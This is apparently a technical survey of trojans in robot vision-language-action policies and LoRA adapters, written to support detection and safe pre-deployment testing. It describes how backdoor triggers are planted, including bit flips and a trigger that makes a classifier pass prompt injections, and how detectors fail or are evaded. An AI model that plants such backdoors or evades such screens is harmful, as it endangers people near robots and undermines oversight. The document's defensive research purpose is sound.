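Each step moves the action by a tenth of the velocity. If a trojan adds an error e to the velocity in the first three steps, the action is off by 3 × 0.1 × e = 0.3e when the normal steps resume. Those later steps could correct the error, but An and colleagues argue that they make it larger, and the final action does go wrong. But when they limited the attack to a very short stretch at the start, the attack success rate on the Goal suite was only 23.9%, compared with 100% for a longer stretch. They think such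 a brief change is hard for the policy to learn. The later steps may also have corrected the error.

An and colleagues define ASR as the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present, so it includes ordinary failures. In simulation, ASR ranged from 57.8% to 100% for triggers based on the state of an object. In one LIBERO-10 test, the trojaned policy failed 64.4% of its tasks with the trigger and 17.2% without it. By BadVLA's formula, the ASR would be about 57%, assuming the trigger had no effect on an untampered policy. An and colleagues also ran the attack on a real Franka arm, but they describe those results only in general terms.

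Subtracting the weights can't show that only the start of the velocity field has changed, because the same weights calculate the velocity at every step and the network receives the current stage of the process as an input. The subtraction would show changes in the language backbone and the action expert, since An and colleagues trained both, but a benign LoRA fine-tune can change the same modules.

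Comparing the velocities themselves might be more informative. A reviewer could give the base and the copy the same image, instruction and noise, then measure the difference at each of the ten steps. A trojan like FlowHijack should produce a large difference near the start, but only when the trigger is in the image, because the attacker's training keeps the velocities close to normal otherwise.

An and colleagues claim that the trojan would be very hard to find by static analysis (examining the model without running the robot). They also suspect that it occupies a small part of the weights that ordinary fine-tuning hardly touches. They didn't compare any weights to test either idea, so it is not known whether a comparison would find the trojan.

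### How small the change can be

A small change to the weights can be enough to create a trojan. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) created trojans by changing 68 bits in a policy's stored weights, without any training. They tested OpenVLA-OFT and Nvidia's robot policy GR00T N1.7, changing bits in the projector or the equivalent connecting module. In simulation, the ASR, calculated with essentially the same formula as BadVLA's, was between 90.2% and 100%. Success without the trigger fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

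The average difference D would almost certainly miss this. OpenVLA's projector has about 71 million weights, so if the 68 bits were all in different weights and each weight moved by 1, D for the projector would be 68 / 71,000,000, or about 0.000001.

An exact comparison with the base would find the trojan if the rest of the copy were identical, because at most 68 weights would differ. But in a fine-tuned copy, where training has changed millions of weights, those weights would stand out only if their changes were unusually large. Zhao and colleagues didn't test any method of finding them.

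### Whether a changed vision encoder is suspicious

Honest developers often have good reasons to train the vision encoder, so even given the INFUSE results, a large change to it doesn't by itself show that a copy is trojaned. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), which turned three vision-language models into robot policies, freezing the vision encoder lowered their success on SimplerEnv by 21 to 42 percentage points. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026), a policy succeeded in 55.6% of trials with a fine-tuned encoder and 32.6% with a frozen one.

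According to *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), the official LoRA setup for π0 and π0.5 leaves the vision encoder trainable along with the adapters. A rule that flagged every changed encoder would therefore flag benign fine-tunes made with that setup.

These results are consistent with the small updates that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a small average change to a module can still have a large effect on the policy. Zhou and colleagues also measured one model, OpenVLA-OFT, which had already learned from robot images. The models in *VLM4VLA* had not been trained to control robots, so their encoders probably had more to learn.

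Which modules a fine-tune should change may depend on its purpose. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports experiments with OpenVLA-OFT on a real xArm-7 arm. When the scene's appearance changed, the method mostly trained the vision encoders. For new objects, it trained one of the vision encoders and the action head, and for changed instructions, it trained the language model. If an uploader says that a copy was fine-tuned only to handle new wording, but the vision encoder has changed most, it is reasonable to ask why. There may be a simple explanation, since the usual recipe adapts every linear layer whatever the purpose.

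A changed vision encoder is weak evidence of a trojan because honest fine-tunes often change it too. An unexpectedly large change could be better evidence, but a reviewer needs to know how large a change to expect from honest fine-tunes with the same base model, training method and type of task.

### Why the comparison needs honest fine-tunes

Research on language models shows that comparing a checkpoint only with its base model can be misleading. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a detector that at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled every model's update to a typical size, the detector flagged none of the clean models and still caught all the trojaned ones in that test. However, the detection threshold for one model family depended on a single clean model.

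*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) pairs each trojan with a clean model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections were not, because the clean models produced similar signs. Every method in the study failed on at least one trojan or attempt to hide one.

A laboratory could do something similar for a robot policy by fine-tuning the official base several times on its own clean demonstrations. It should vary the settings, because an uploader's settings may be unknown. If D for the projector were between 0.00002 and 0.00005 in ten honest fine-tunes and 0.0004 in the suspect copy, that would justify a closer look. But even with no false alarms in ten clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

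Some weight checks don't need a base model. The closest evidence comes from *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which tested vision-language models with trojans made by editing the weights directly. An AI agent inspected the weights without a clean copy for comparison and without running the model. It flagged every edited model and no clean ones. One sign it found was altered projector weights that carried signals through normally inactive channels. This is encouraging because VLAs contain many of the same parts. However, a localized edit is probably easier to see than a trojan spread through the weights by training. The agent also looked for links to particular output words, which a robot policy with a continuous action head doesn't have.

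Results for standalone vision encoders are more mixed. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test for signs of a trojan in the early layers, but the test found no clear sign of one type of attack. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares language models with trusted clean checkpoints to find unusual rows and changes concentrated in a few directions. The paper states that its measurements don't establish how accurate such a detector would be in general.

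For robot policies, researchers have worked more on detectors that monitor activations while the policy runs, such as *TMT* (2026), than on weight comparison. A weight comparison can help a reviewer decide which copies and modules to test further, but on present evidence it shouldn't be the only reason to approve or reject a copy.

### Models the attacks have not covered

None of the four attacks described here has a published test on Octo. BadVLA reports tests on OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and Zhou and colleagues tested those two and π0.5. An and colleagues tested only π0 and left diffusion policies, which include Octo, for future work.

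The OpenVLA results may be a poor guide to Octo, because an honest fine-tune that follows the Octo developers' recipe may change every module. Nobody seems to have published how large those changes normally are. But Octo is much smaller and cheaper to fine-tune than OpenVLA, so a laboratory that uses it could produce its own honest fine-tunes for comparison.

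## Screening adapters from their weights alone

A hub with thousands of adapters can't run each one on a robot, but a program can check the weights in every file. Three studies have tried to detect trojans this way, mostly in adapters for language models. All three report perfect or nearly perfect detection in their main tests, but two also report failures when the base model, the rank or the type of attack changed.

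### How the method works

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers and use them to decide whether it contains a trojan. They expect a trojan to be a simple rule, such as "when the trigger appears, write this word", and they expect a simple rule to leave a more concentrated change in the weights than an ordinary skill does. The method has four steps:

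1. Multiply the adapter's two factors to rebuild the weight update, ΔW = BA, for four matrices in one attention layer (a layer in which each token draws on information from other tokens).
2. Find the singular values of each update.
3. Describe each update with five numbers.
4. Give the resulting 4 × 5 = 20 numbers to a classifier trained on adapters already known to be clean or trojaned.

An update ΔW of rank r is a sum of r simple changes, each of which responds to one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ are the strengths of these changes, from largest to smallest. A standard shortcut computes them quickly from an r × r matrix that has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter, this matrix has only 256 entries.

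Two of the five numbers measure the size of the update. One is σ₁ itself, and the other is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Two more measure how concentrated the update is. The largest value's share is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

and the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), with pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Entropy is low when one or two changes dominate and high when all of them are about equally strong. Two invented rank-4 updates show the difference:

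| Singular values | Largest value's share | Entropy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 8.1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the four shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the entropy is 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 + 0 = 0.64. The second row has the highest entropy possible at rank 4, which is ln 4, or 1.39. The maximum is 2.77 at rank 16 and 3.47 at rank 32, so an entropy that is normal at one rank may be unusual at another.

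The fifth number, the kurtosis, is computed from the entries of ΔW, not its singular values. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For an update with 100 entries, the kurtosis is 1 if half are 0.1 and half are −0.1, but 50 if 98 are zero, one is 1 and one is −1.

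Multiplying the whole update by a constant, as the α setting does, changes σ₁ and the norm but not the share, entropy or kurtosis.

The classifier is a logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. An adapter that scores above a chosen threshold counts as trojaned.

### Perfect scores on familiar triggers

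Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, and calibrated each classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 trojaned ones. The clean adapters came from eight datasets, covering tasks such as coding, arithmetic and question answering. When tested on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new trojaned ones, each classifier labeled all 100 correctly.

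None of the five measurements would have done as well alone. Averaged over the four matrices, the two measures of size had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.65 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The share and entropy had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83. Kurtosis ranged from 0.79 on Gemma to 0.98 on Llama, and a different measurement had the highest AUC on each model.

For some adapters, the researchers could also read from the weights what the trojan was meant to write. They took the strongest change in one of the Llama matrices and listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it promoted most. When 5% of an adapter's training examples were poisoned, a token from the attacker's word "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average. When 1% were poisoned, it was usually missing from the list, but the classifier still flagged such adapters.

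The test was easier than screening a hub would be. The trojaned adapters used the same two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", in both calibration and testing, so the study doesn't measure detection of an unfamiliar trigger. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight calibration datasets. The paper doesn't list the tasks used for the trojaned adapters, and if they differed from those of the clean adapters, the classifier may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. The paper also reports no attack success rates, so it isn't clear how well the trojans worked.

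The method examines only layer 21. The description of the setup suggests that the adapters changed only that layer, whereas an OpenVLA adapter made with the developers' recipe changes every linear layer. The choice of layer strongly affects how well the method separates clean from trojaned adapters. On a combined separation score, layer 21 got 0.79 and layer 9 got 0.07.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or try to avoid it. They acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread the weight change more evenly, perhaps weakening the trojan, but they didn't test this.

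### A detector that stopped working on a larger model

In the May 2026 preprint *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle also found a measurement that perfectly separated clean and trojaned adapters, but it failed on a larger model. With the adapters, a language model labeled prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions past an AI system. The trojan made the model label injections as harmless if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which is worded like a citation to an internet standard.

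Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the update for each of 196 matrices, adjusted it for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of the norms within each adapter. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 30 trojaned adapters had a higher standard deviation than any of the four clean ones.

The lowest trojaned value was only about 1% above the highest clean value. Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among the four clean adapters, which guaranteed that none of those four would cause a false alarm. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of having the highest value of the five and causing a false alarm.

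The same measurement did little better than chance on the 7B version of Qwen:

| Base model | Clean and trojaned adapters | AUC, variation between norms | AUC, average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

None of the 19 measurements Lelle tried on the 7B model had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught nine of the 19 trojaned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. Some of the trojans rarely worked, which made them harder to detect, but strong ones were also hard to detect. Three adapters whose triggers worked 96% of the time on average had the same average variation between norms as the clean adapters.

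The main cause was the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the 1.5B model, a trojan shifted the measurement by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, the shift was only about a quarter of that standard deviation, so changing the seed usually had a larger effect than adding a trojan.

On Llama, the variation between norms failed to separate the clean adapters from the trojaned ones, but the average norm separated them perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only three adapters of each kind, a meaningless measurement has a one-in-20 chance of ranking all the trojaned ones highest. With 19 measurements to choose from, it would not be surprising if at least one did so by luck.

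The rank-16 threshold also failed when Lelle applied it to Qwen 1.5B adapters of other ranks. It missed all three trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. New thresholds for each rank again separated trojaned adapters from clean ones, though only six adapters were available at each rank. A defender can read the rank from the configuration file and choose the right threshold, but someone first has to train clean adapters at that rank.

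### Why the two studies disagree

Lelle's results are nearly the opposite of those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle found that measures of size worked best on the 1.5B model and that most measures of concentration were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, although average entropy reached 0.81.

The choice of clean adapters may explain much of this. Lelle trained them all on the same task with the same settings, so even a 1% difference in norm stood out. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, and their norms probably varied much more for reasons unrelated to trojans. Adapters on a real hub also differ in training length, learning rate and rank, which would almost certainly hide a 1% difference.

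Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only attention matrices, while Lelle also examined feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. In Lelle's 1.5B adapters, the trojan increased the norms of the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4% on average and those of the feed-forward matrices by 1.9% to 2.9%.

Another experiment suggests that the feed-forward matrices were important to the trojan. Lelle ran a trojaned adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. With nothing replaced, the trigger worked on 73.3% of the prompts. Replacing the outputs of one type of feed-forward matrix in the most affected layers reduced this to 3.3%, while replacing those of an attention matrix never reduced it below 46.7%. The experiment used only one pair of adapters, but it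 is a good reason not to screen attention matrices alone.

### Lelle's behavioural probe

Lelle also tested a detector that runs the model, and it transferred better to other models. The detector adds each of about 20 phrases to the start of known injection prompts and records how often the model labels the result as harmless. It then calculates the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average.

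On one clean adapter, no phrase worked more than 2% of the time. On a strongly trojaned one, the best phrase worked every time, while phrases worked 30% of the time on average, a gap of 70 percentage points. Lelle set the threshold for the gap at 2.5 points.

The exact trigger doesn't have to be on the list, because the trojaned Qwen 1.5B model responded to almost any RFC citation. When the list included other RFC citations, the probe caught all 30 trojaned adapters. With no RFC citations on the list, it caught 25 and missed five that had weak trojans. The weight measurement had caught those five.

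The thresholds from the 1.5B model also correctly classified all seven adapters tested on Qwen 7B and all four on Llama. However, only two of those 11 adapters were clean, so the result is very weak evidence about false alarms.

The phrases that belong on the list are hard to predict. The Llama model, trained with the same trigger, responded to the opening "per" instead of "RFC". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless control, activated the trojan 85% to 90% of the time in the two strongly trojaned adapters.

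The probe did much worse with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When the list contained nothing similar to it, the gaps for three trojaned adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and the gap for a clean one was 2.9, which was above the original threshold. The gap therefore couldn't separate the trojaned adapters from the clean one. The average rate was somewhat more useful and clearly flagged two of the three trojaned adapters.

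The probe also relies on knowing which output the attacker wants, in this case the label "harmless". A robot policy has no single equivalent, since an attacker might want the arm to drop something, freeze or do a different task.

### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to learn the signs of a trojan, instead of relying on measurements chosen in advance, such as entropy. The paper introduces a dataset of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters for this purpose. For Llama-2-7B, the detector takes as input two attention updates from each of 32 layers, over a billion numbers in total.

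When the training and test adapters contained the same kind of trojan, PEFTGuard was at least 98% accurate in the main tests. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters. It also worked across different ranks better than Lelle's thresholds did. A detector trained on rank-256 adapters was between 96% and 100% accurate at ranks from 8 to 2,048.

The detector did much worse on triggers it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They trained a detector on each kind and tested it on the other three. In 11 of these 12 tests, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The exception was the detector trained on sentence structure, which was 95% accurate on biblical style.

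The failures were partly due to the detector's threshold. The detector trained on the fixed sentence was only 64% accurate on biblical style, but its AUC was 0.965, so it ranked most trojaned adapters above most clean ones. A better threshold would have improved accuracy, but choosing one would normally require examples of the unfamiliar attack.

Training on three kinds of trigger together, with a modified training method, raised accuracy on the fourth substantially, to between 90% and 95%. But all four kinds belonged to the same small family of text attacks, and a hub can't know whether the next attacker's trigger will be as similar to those used in training.

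A new base model usually requires a new detector, because PEFTGuard accepts only matrices of the size it was trained on. A detector can also fail on adapters made with a different method. One trained on LoRA adapters was only 50% accurate on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC was 0, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every trojaned one.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who adjusted their adapters to avoid detection. They conclude that this seriously damages the adapter, but some of their results are less reassuring. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97.1%, and the trigger still produced the attacker's answer 79% of the time on average. The simulated attacker had the same training data and settings as the defender, which is a strong assumption, although Sun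 and colleagues have published the data.

### What a hub would do with the flags

A detector with a perfect test score can still produce many false alarms on a hub. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues saw none among 50 clean adapters for each model. If the true false-positive rate were f, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be (1 − f)⁵⁰, which is 5% when f is 5.8%. The result is therefore still compatible with a rate of 5.8%. Among 10,000 clean adapters, that rate would produce about 580 false alarms.

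Pooling the results for the three models gives 150 clean adapters without a false alarm and lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 2%, or 200 in 10,000 clean adapters. But each model had its own classifier, so the pooled limit applies to their average, and one classifier's rate could be higher. Both limits assume that the adapters on the hub resemble the test adapters.

Now suppose that a hub has 10,000 adapters, five of which contain a trojan, and that its detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters. All these figures are invented, and the number of trojans could be much lower. On average:

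- true alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = about 100
- share of flags that are real: 4.5 / 104.5 = about 4%

The detector is still useful because it narrows 10,000 adapters to about 105 that include most of the trojaned ones. If a more careful test took two hours per adapter, checking the flagged ones would take about 210 hours instead of 20,000. But removing an adapter or publicly accusing its uploader just because it was flagged would be wrong about 96% of the time.

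For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.045%, or one in 2,200. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate was that low, researchers would have to test it on about 6,650 clean adapters with no false alarms. Training that many adapters for a robot model would be very expensive.

A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, about four trojaned adapters and one clean one would fail both tests. In practice, the mistakes may well be related, because a clean adapter trained on very unusual data might have odd weights and also behave oddly in a test.

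If an adapter passes, the chance that it contains a trojan falls from 0.05% to about 0.005% in this example. This reduction depends on the detector catching 90% of trojans, and none of the three studies establishes that rate for attacks unlike those the detector was trained on.

### Whether this would work on robot adapters

None of the three studies tested VLA adapters. Sun and colleagues came closest by testing PEFTGuard on adapters for an image classifier (ViT-base) and a small vision-language model (Qwen2-VL-2B), and it was over 99% accurate on both. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image for the classifier and a written phrase for the vision-language model. The detector had trained on the same attack each time, so these results don't show how well it would detect an adapter with a new trigger, such as an object in a robot's camera image.

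The biggest concern is that benign robot adapters may also make narrow, concentrated changes. A laboratory might train one on 50 demonstrations of a single task, with one arm and one camera. If the adapter mainly has to learn that the camera has moved to the left, a single strong change could dominate the update. A benign update with singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 0 would have the same share and entropy as a trojaned one with those values. The language-model studies don't measure how common such updates are among robot adapters.

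Screening could also miss a trojan, because learning a difficult new task could require a large, varied update, and a trojan might add little to it. A robot trojan may also be more complex than a rule for writing one word. Opening the gripper when a mug appears is a simple rule, but carrying out a different task from start to finish probably takes a more complicated one.

A LoRA screen would also miss the separately trained parts of some robot releases, such as the action head and projector supplied with the LIBERO-10 adapter.

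Subtracting the base weights from a merged checkpoint recovers the update, but rounding adds thousands of tiny singular values, which can make a concentrated update look much more spread out. For example, adding 4,093 values of 0.001 to the earlier example of 8, 1 and 1 lowers the largest value's share from 0.80 to 0.57 and raises the entropy from 0.64 to about 3.5. If the model card gives the rank, the reviewer can keep only that many of the largest values, which removes most of the effect. If the rank is unknown, a sharp drop in the singular values may reveal it.

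Checking which tokens an update promotes might be worth trying on the original OpenVLA, because it outputs actions as tokens. For example, a reviewer could check whether the strongest change in an update promotes the token that opens the gripper. Finding this wouldn't prove that the adapter contains a trojan, because benign adapters also have to change how often the model outputs each action. The method wouldn't work directly on π0, which outputs continuous actions.

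A convincing test would need many clean adapters for the same base model, trained on different tasks, robot arms and cameras, with different seeds and ranks. It would also need several kinds of trojan, including at least one that the detector was not trained on. Some of the clean adapters should be trained on demonstrations that include the trigger object but show the robot behaving normally, as in the language-model study that paired each trojan with a clean model.

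Before doing all of that, researchers could run a detector on robot adapters already on a hub to get a rough idea of its false-positive rate, though not of how many trojans it misses. All three studies used adapters that the researchers had trained themselves. If a detector flagged 30% of public robot adapters, it would be of little use as an automatic filter, since it is unlikely that nearly a third of them contain trojans.

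### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some trojans are provably impossible to detect in practice, so better detectors can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, each under assumptions common in cryptography or theoretical computer science.

The first result concerns a tester who can run a model but can't look inside it, and it applies to classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the trojaned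 model and the original give different answers.

Ordinary testing therefore can't be guaranteed to find every trojan. Inspecting the weights might still reveal one, because the construction doesn't hide the component that checks signatures.

The second result covers a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. In the main example, the network's answer is the sign of

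w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where x is the input, the g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The attacker chooses random-looking g's and b's that share a hidden relationship with a secret vector. Adding that vector to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and the network gives the opposite answer.

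Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing these weights from honest random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption methods on them. A second version, for a one-layer network with a different function in place of the cosine, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of noisy data. If these assumptions are true, no practical detector, including one that uses singular values or entropy, can do noticeably better than guessing on such networks.

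Unlike these networks, robot policies have many layers, and training changes most of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan would survive further training. An adapter also gives the attacker less freedom, because the defender can get the base weights from the official source.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary attackers, such as someone who trains a policy on poisoned demonstrations, can hide their trojans. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning the data probably wouldn't produce a trojan that is undetectable in their strict sense, because existing methods can find statistical traces of it. The published attacks on robot policies come with no proof that they are undetectable.

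The triggers also differ. In the theorem, the attacker makes small, exact changes to the model's input values. Someone who puts a blue cup on a table can't control the camera image that precisely without access to the video feed.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an alternative to detection, in which the supplier proves that the training followed an agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the attacker in the second result changes nothing else. Uploaders normally provide only the finished weights, so users have no such proof to check. A hub that screens adapters should therefore use the label "not flagged" rather than "trojan-free" for those that pass.

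## Testing a checkpoint before it runs on a robot

Inspecting the weights can leave a reviewer with several suspect copies, or with one that passed but may still contain a trojan. The next step is to run the policy and watch what it does. A test can catch a trojan only if something in the test triggers it, so most of the effort goes into choosing the scenes.

### Why a benchmark run misses a trojan

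A normal benchmark run has no trigger in it. A standard LIBERO run has 50 trials of each task, or 2,000 across the four suites, and the attacker's mug appears in none of them unless the attacker picked an object that LIBERO already uses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trojans of all kinds as dormant in normal testing. The report covers a multi-year research programme on trojan detection at IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

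A reviewer might hope that the trojan at least makes the policy slightly worse at its ordinary work. In the INFUSE tests, Zhou and colleagues measured a clean success rate of 95.0% for the trojaned OpenVLA and 96.4% for a normal one. The number of trials per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

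With p₁ = 0.964 and p₂ = 0.950, this gives 7.84 × 0.0822 / 0.000196, or about 3,300 trials per model. A standard run of 2,000 would have a 59% chance of detecting the difference. On a real arm, at three minutes per trial, 3,300 trials would take 165 hours for each model. The reviewer would then know only that one model is slightly worse than the other, which is also true of many pairs of fine-tunes without trojans.

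A trojan is even harder to detect in a weak policy. On Zhou and colleagues' Franka arm, the normal model completed 29.3% of its tasks and the trojaned one 28.3%. Telling them apart by success rate would take about 32,000 trials per model.

Very few trials are needed to expose a trojaned policy when the trigger object is on the table. On LIBERO-Spatial, the trojaned OpenVLA completed 2.0% of its tasks with the trigger in view, while the normal model completed 96.2%. If the trials are independent, the trojaned policy has about a 90% chance of failing all five of five such trials, while the normal model's chance is less than one in ten million.

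On the Franka arm, the trigger lowered success from 28.3% to 5.3%. A reviewer would need about 38 trials with the trigger object and 38 without it to detect this drop. Unexpected failures stand out more on the tasks a checkpoint does best, so it makes sense to test it on those.

### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheap and harmless tests first:

1. Run the exact files intended for the robot in a simulator, on tasks that the uploader says the policy can do.
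2. Run a reference model on the same scenes.
3. Add objects, change the background, alter the arm's starting pose and reword the instruction, first one at a time and then in combination.
4. Record the images, instructions and actions as well as whether the task succeeded.
5. Repeat a selection of the tests on the real arm, slowly and with a force limit, while nobody is within reach.

Simulation allows thousands of trials with no risk of physical damage. But a policy fine-tuned on one laboratory's camera images may be useless in a simulator, and a simulated mug may not look enough like the real one to trigger a backdoor. For such a policy, the reviewer can photograph their own workspace with and without each object, feed the images to the model, and compare the actions it outputs, all without moving the arm. This takes seconds per image, but it won't show errors that build up over a whole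 task.

**The reference model.** The official base model is a good reference if it can already do the task. If it can't, the user can fine-tune it on their own demonstrations. Both models should face identical scenes with the same object positions, and for π0 the same starting noise, so that luck in the set-up affects them equally. The useful quantity is how much further the copy's success falls than the reference's:

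excess drop = (copy without the object − copy with it) − (reference without it − reference with it)

Suppose a red mug lowers the copy's success rate from 92% to 40% and the reference's from 90% to 84%. The copy's drop exceeds the reference's by 52 − 6 = 46 points, which needs an explanation. If the mug had instead lowered the reference's rate to 45%, the excess would be only 7 points, and the mug would probably just be getting in the way.

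A reference can mislead in two ways. If it already fails nearly everything, its score has little room to drop, so the copy's larger drop may reflect only the reference's weakness. If the base model contains a trojan, the copy and the reference will both fail, which looks like an ordinary weakness. A second reference from another model family would help in the second case because it is unlikely to have the same trojan.

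**Combinations.** In BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues paired an object with a phrase. A tester who changes one thing at a time would never produce that pair. Testing every combination of 100 objects, 20 wordings and five starting poses takes 10,000 scenes, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real arm.

The test log should show which object the arm handled and the whole path it took, as well as whether each trial succeeded. A trojan that briefly opens the gripper may still let the arm pick the object up again and finish the task. *TMT* points out that when a trojan redirects the robot towards another goal, each action can look normal, because ordinary tasks also involve approaching objects and opening the gripper. When a trial fails, the reviewer can compare the logged path with the reference's path in the same scene.

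In trials on the real arm, the robot's controller should enforce the force and speed limits, so that the policy can't change them. Soft objects are safer than tools or glass, and someone outside the arm's reach should hold the emergency stop. Slowing the arm may change the policy's behaviour, because the arm moves less between camera images than it would at normal speed. The reference policy should therefore run under the same limits. The last trials should be at working speed, still with nobody within the arm's reach.

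### How often clean models fail when the scene changes

Without a reference for comparison, a reviewer would mistake many harmless models for trojaned ones. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a version of LIBERO that changes the scenes in seven ways, including the camera's position, the lighting and the arm's starting pose. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the changes in wording as synonyms, such as "grasp" for "pick up", or different sentence structures with the same meaning.

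The table shows how often four clean models completed their tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the results for ABot-M0, a recent robot policy. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports those for ΔWAM, a world action model, which is a close relative of a VLA.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 4% | 32% | 61% | 96% |
| Camera position | 1% | 56% | 66% | 61% |
| Wording | 23% | 80% | 84% | 91% |
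| Lighting | 8% | 89% | 95% | 87% |
| Background | 35% | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| All seven changes | 16% | 70% | 80% | 88% |

ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of its tasks in the standard scenes but only 61% from altered starting poses, a fall of about 36 points. A high average score can also hide a serious weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that ranked fourth of 14 on the benchmark overall, but its success rate fell by 78.8 points to 9.8% when the camera moved.

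Changing the arm's starting pose may not be a useful test for a trojan. Clean OpenVLA failed 96.5% of its trials from altered poses, and the trojaned policies in the State Backdoor study failed 89.5% to 98.3% of theirs. The two studies used different poses and tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw a downloaded OpenVLA fail from an altered pose would learn almost nothing about whether it was trojaned.

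Adding an object or changing the background is a better test for most models than moving the camera, because clean policies handle these changes fairly well. In the BadVLA tests, adding a red mug lowered the untampered policy's score by only 3.3 points. If a copy of OpenVLA-OFT performs far worse when a mug appears, ordinary fragility is a much less likely explanation than it would be after a camera change.

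Published results also vary too much to replace a reference run on the user's own machine. *LIBERO-Plus* reports a total of 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports 71.4%. This 1.8-point difference is larger than the one between Zhou and colleagues' trojaned and normal models.

### What a pass means

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

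1 − 0.05^(1/n)

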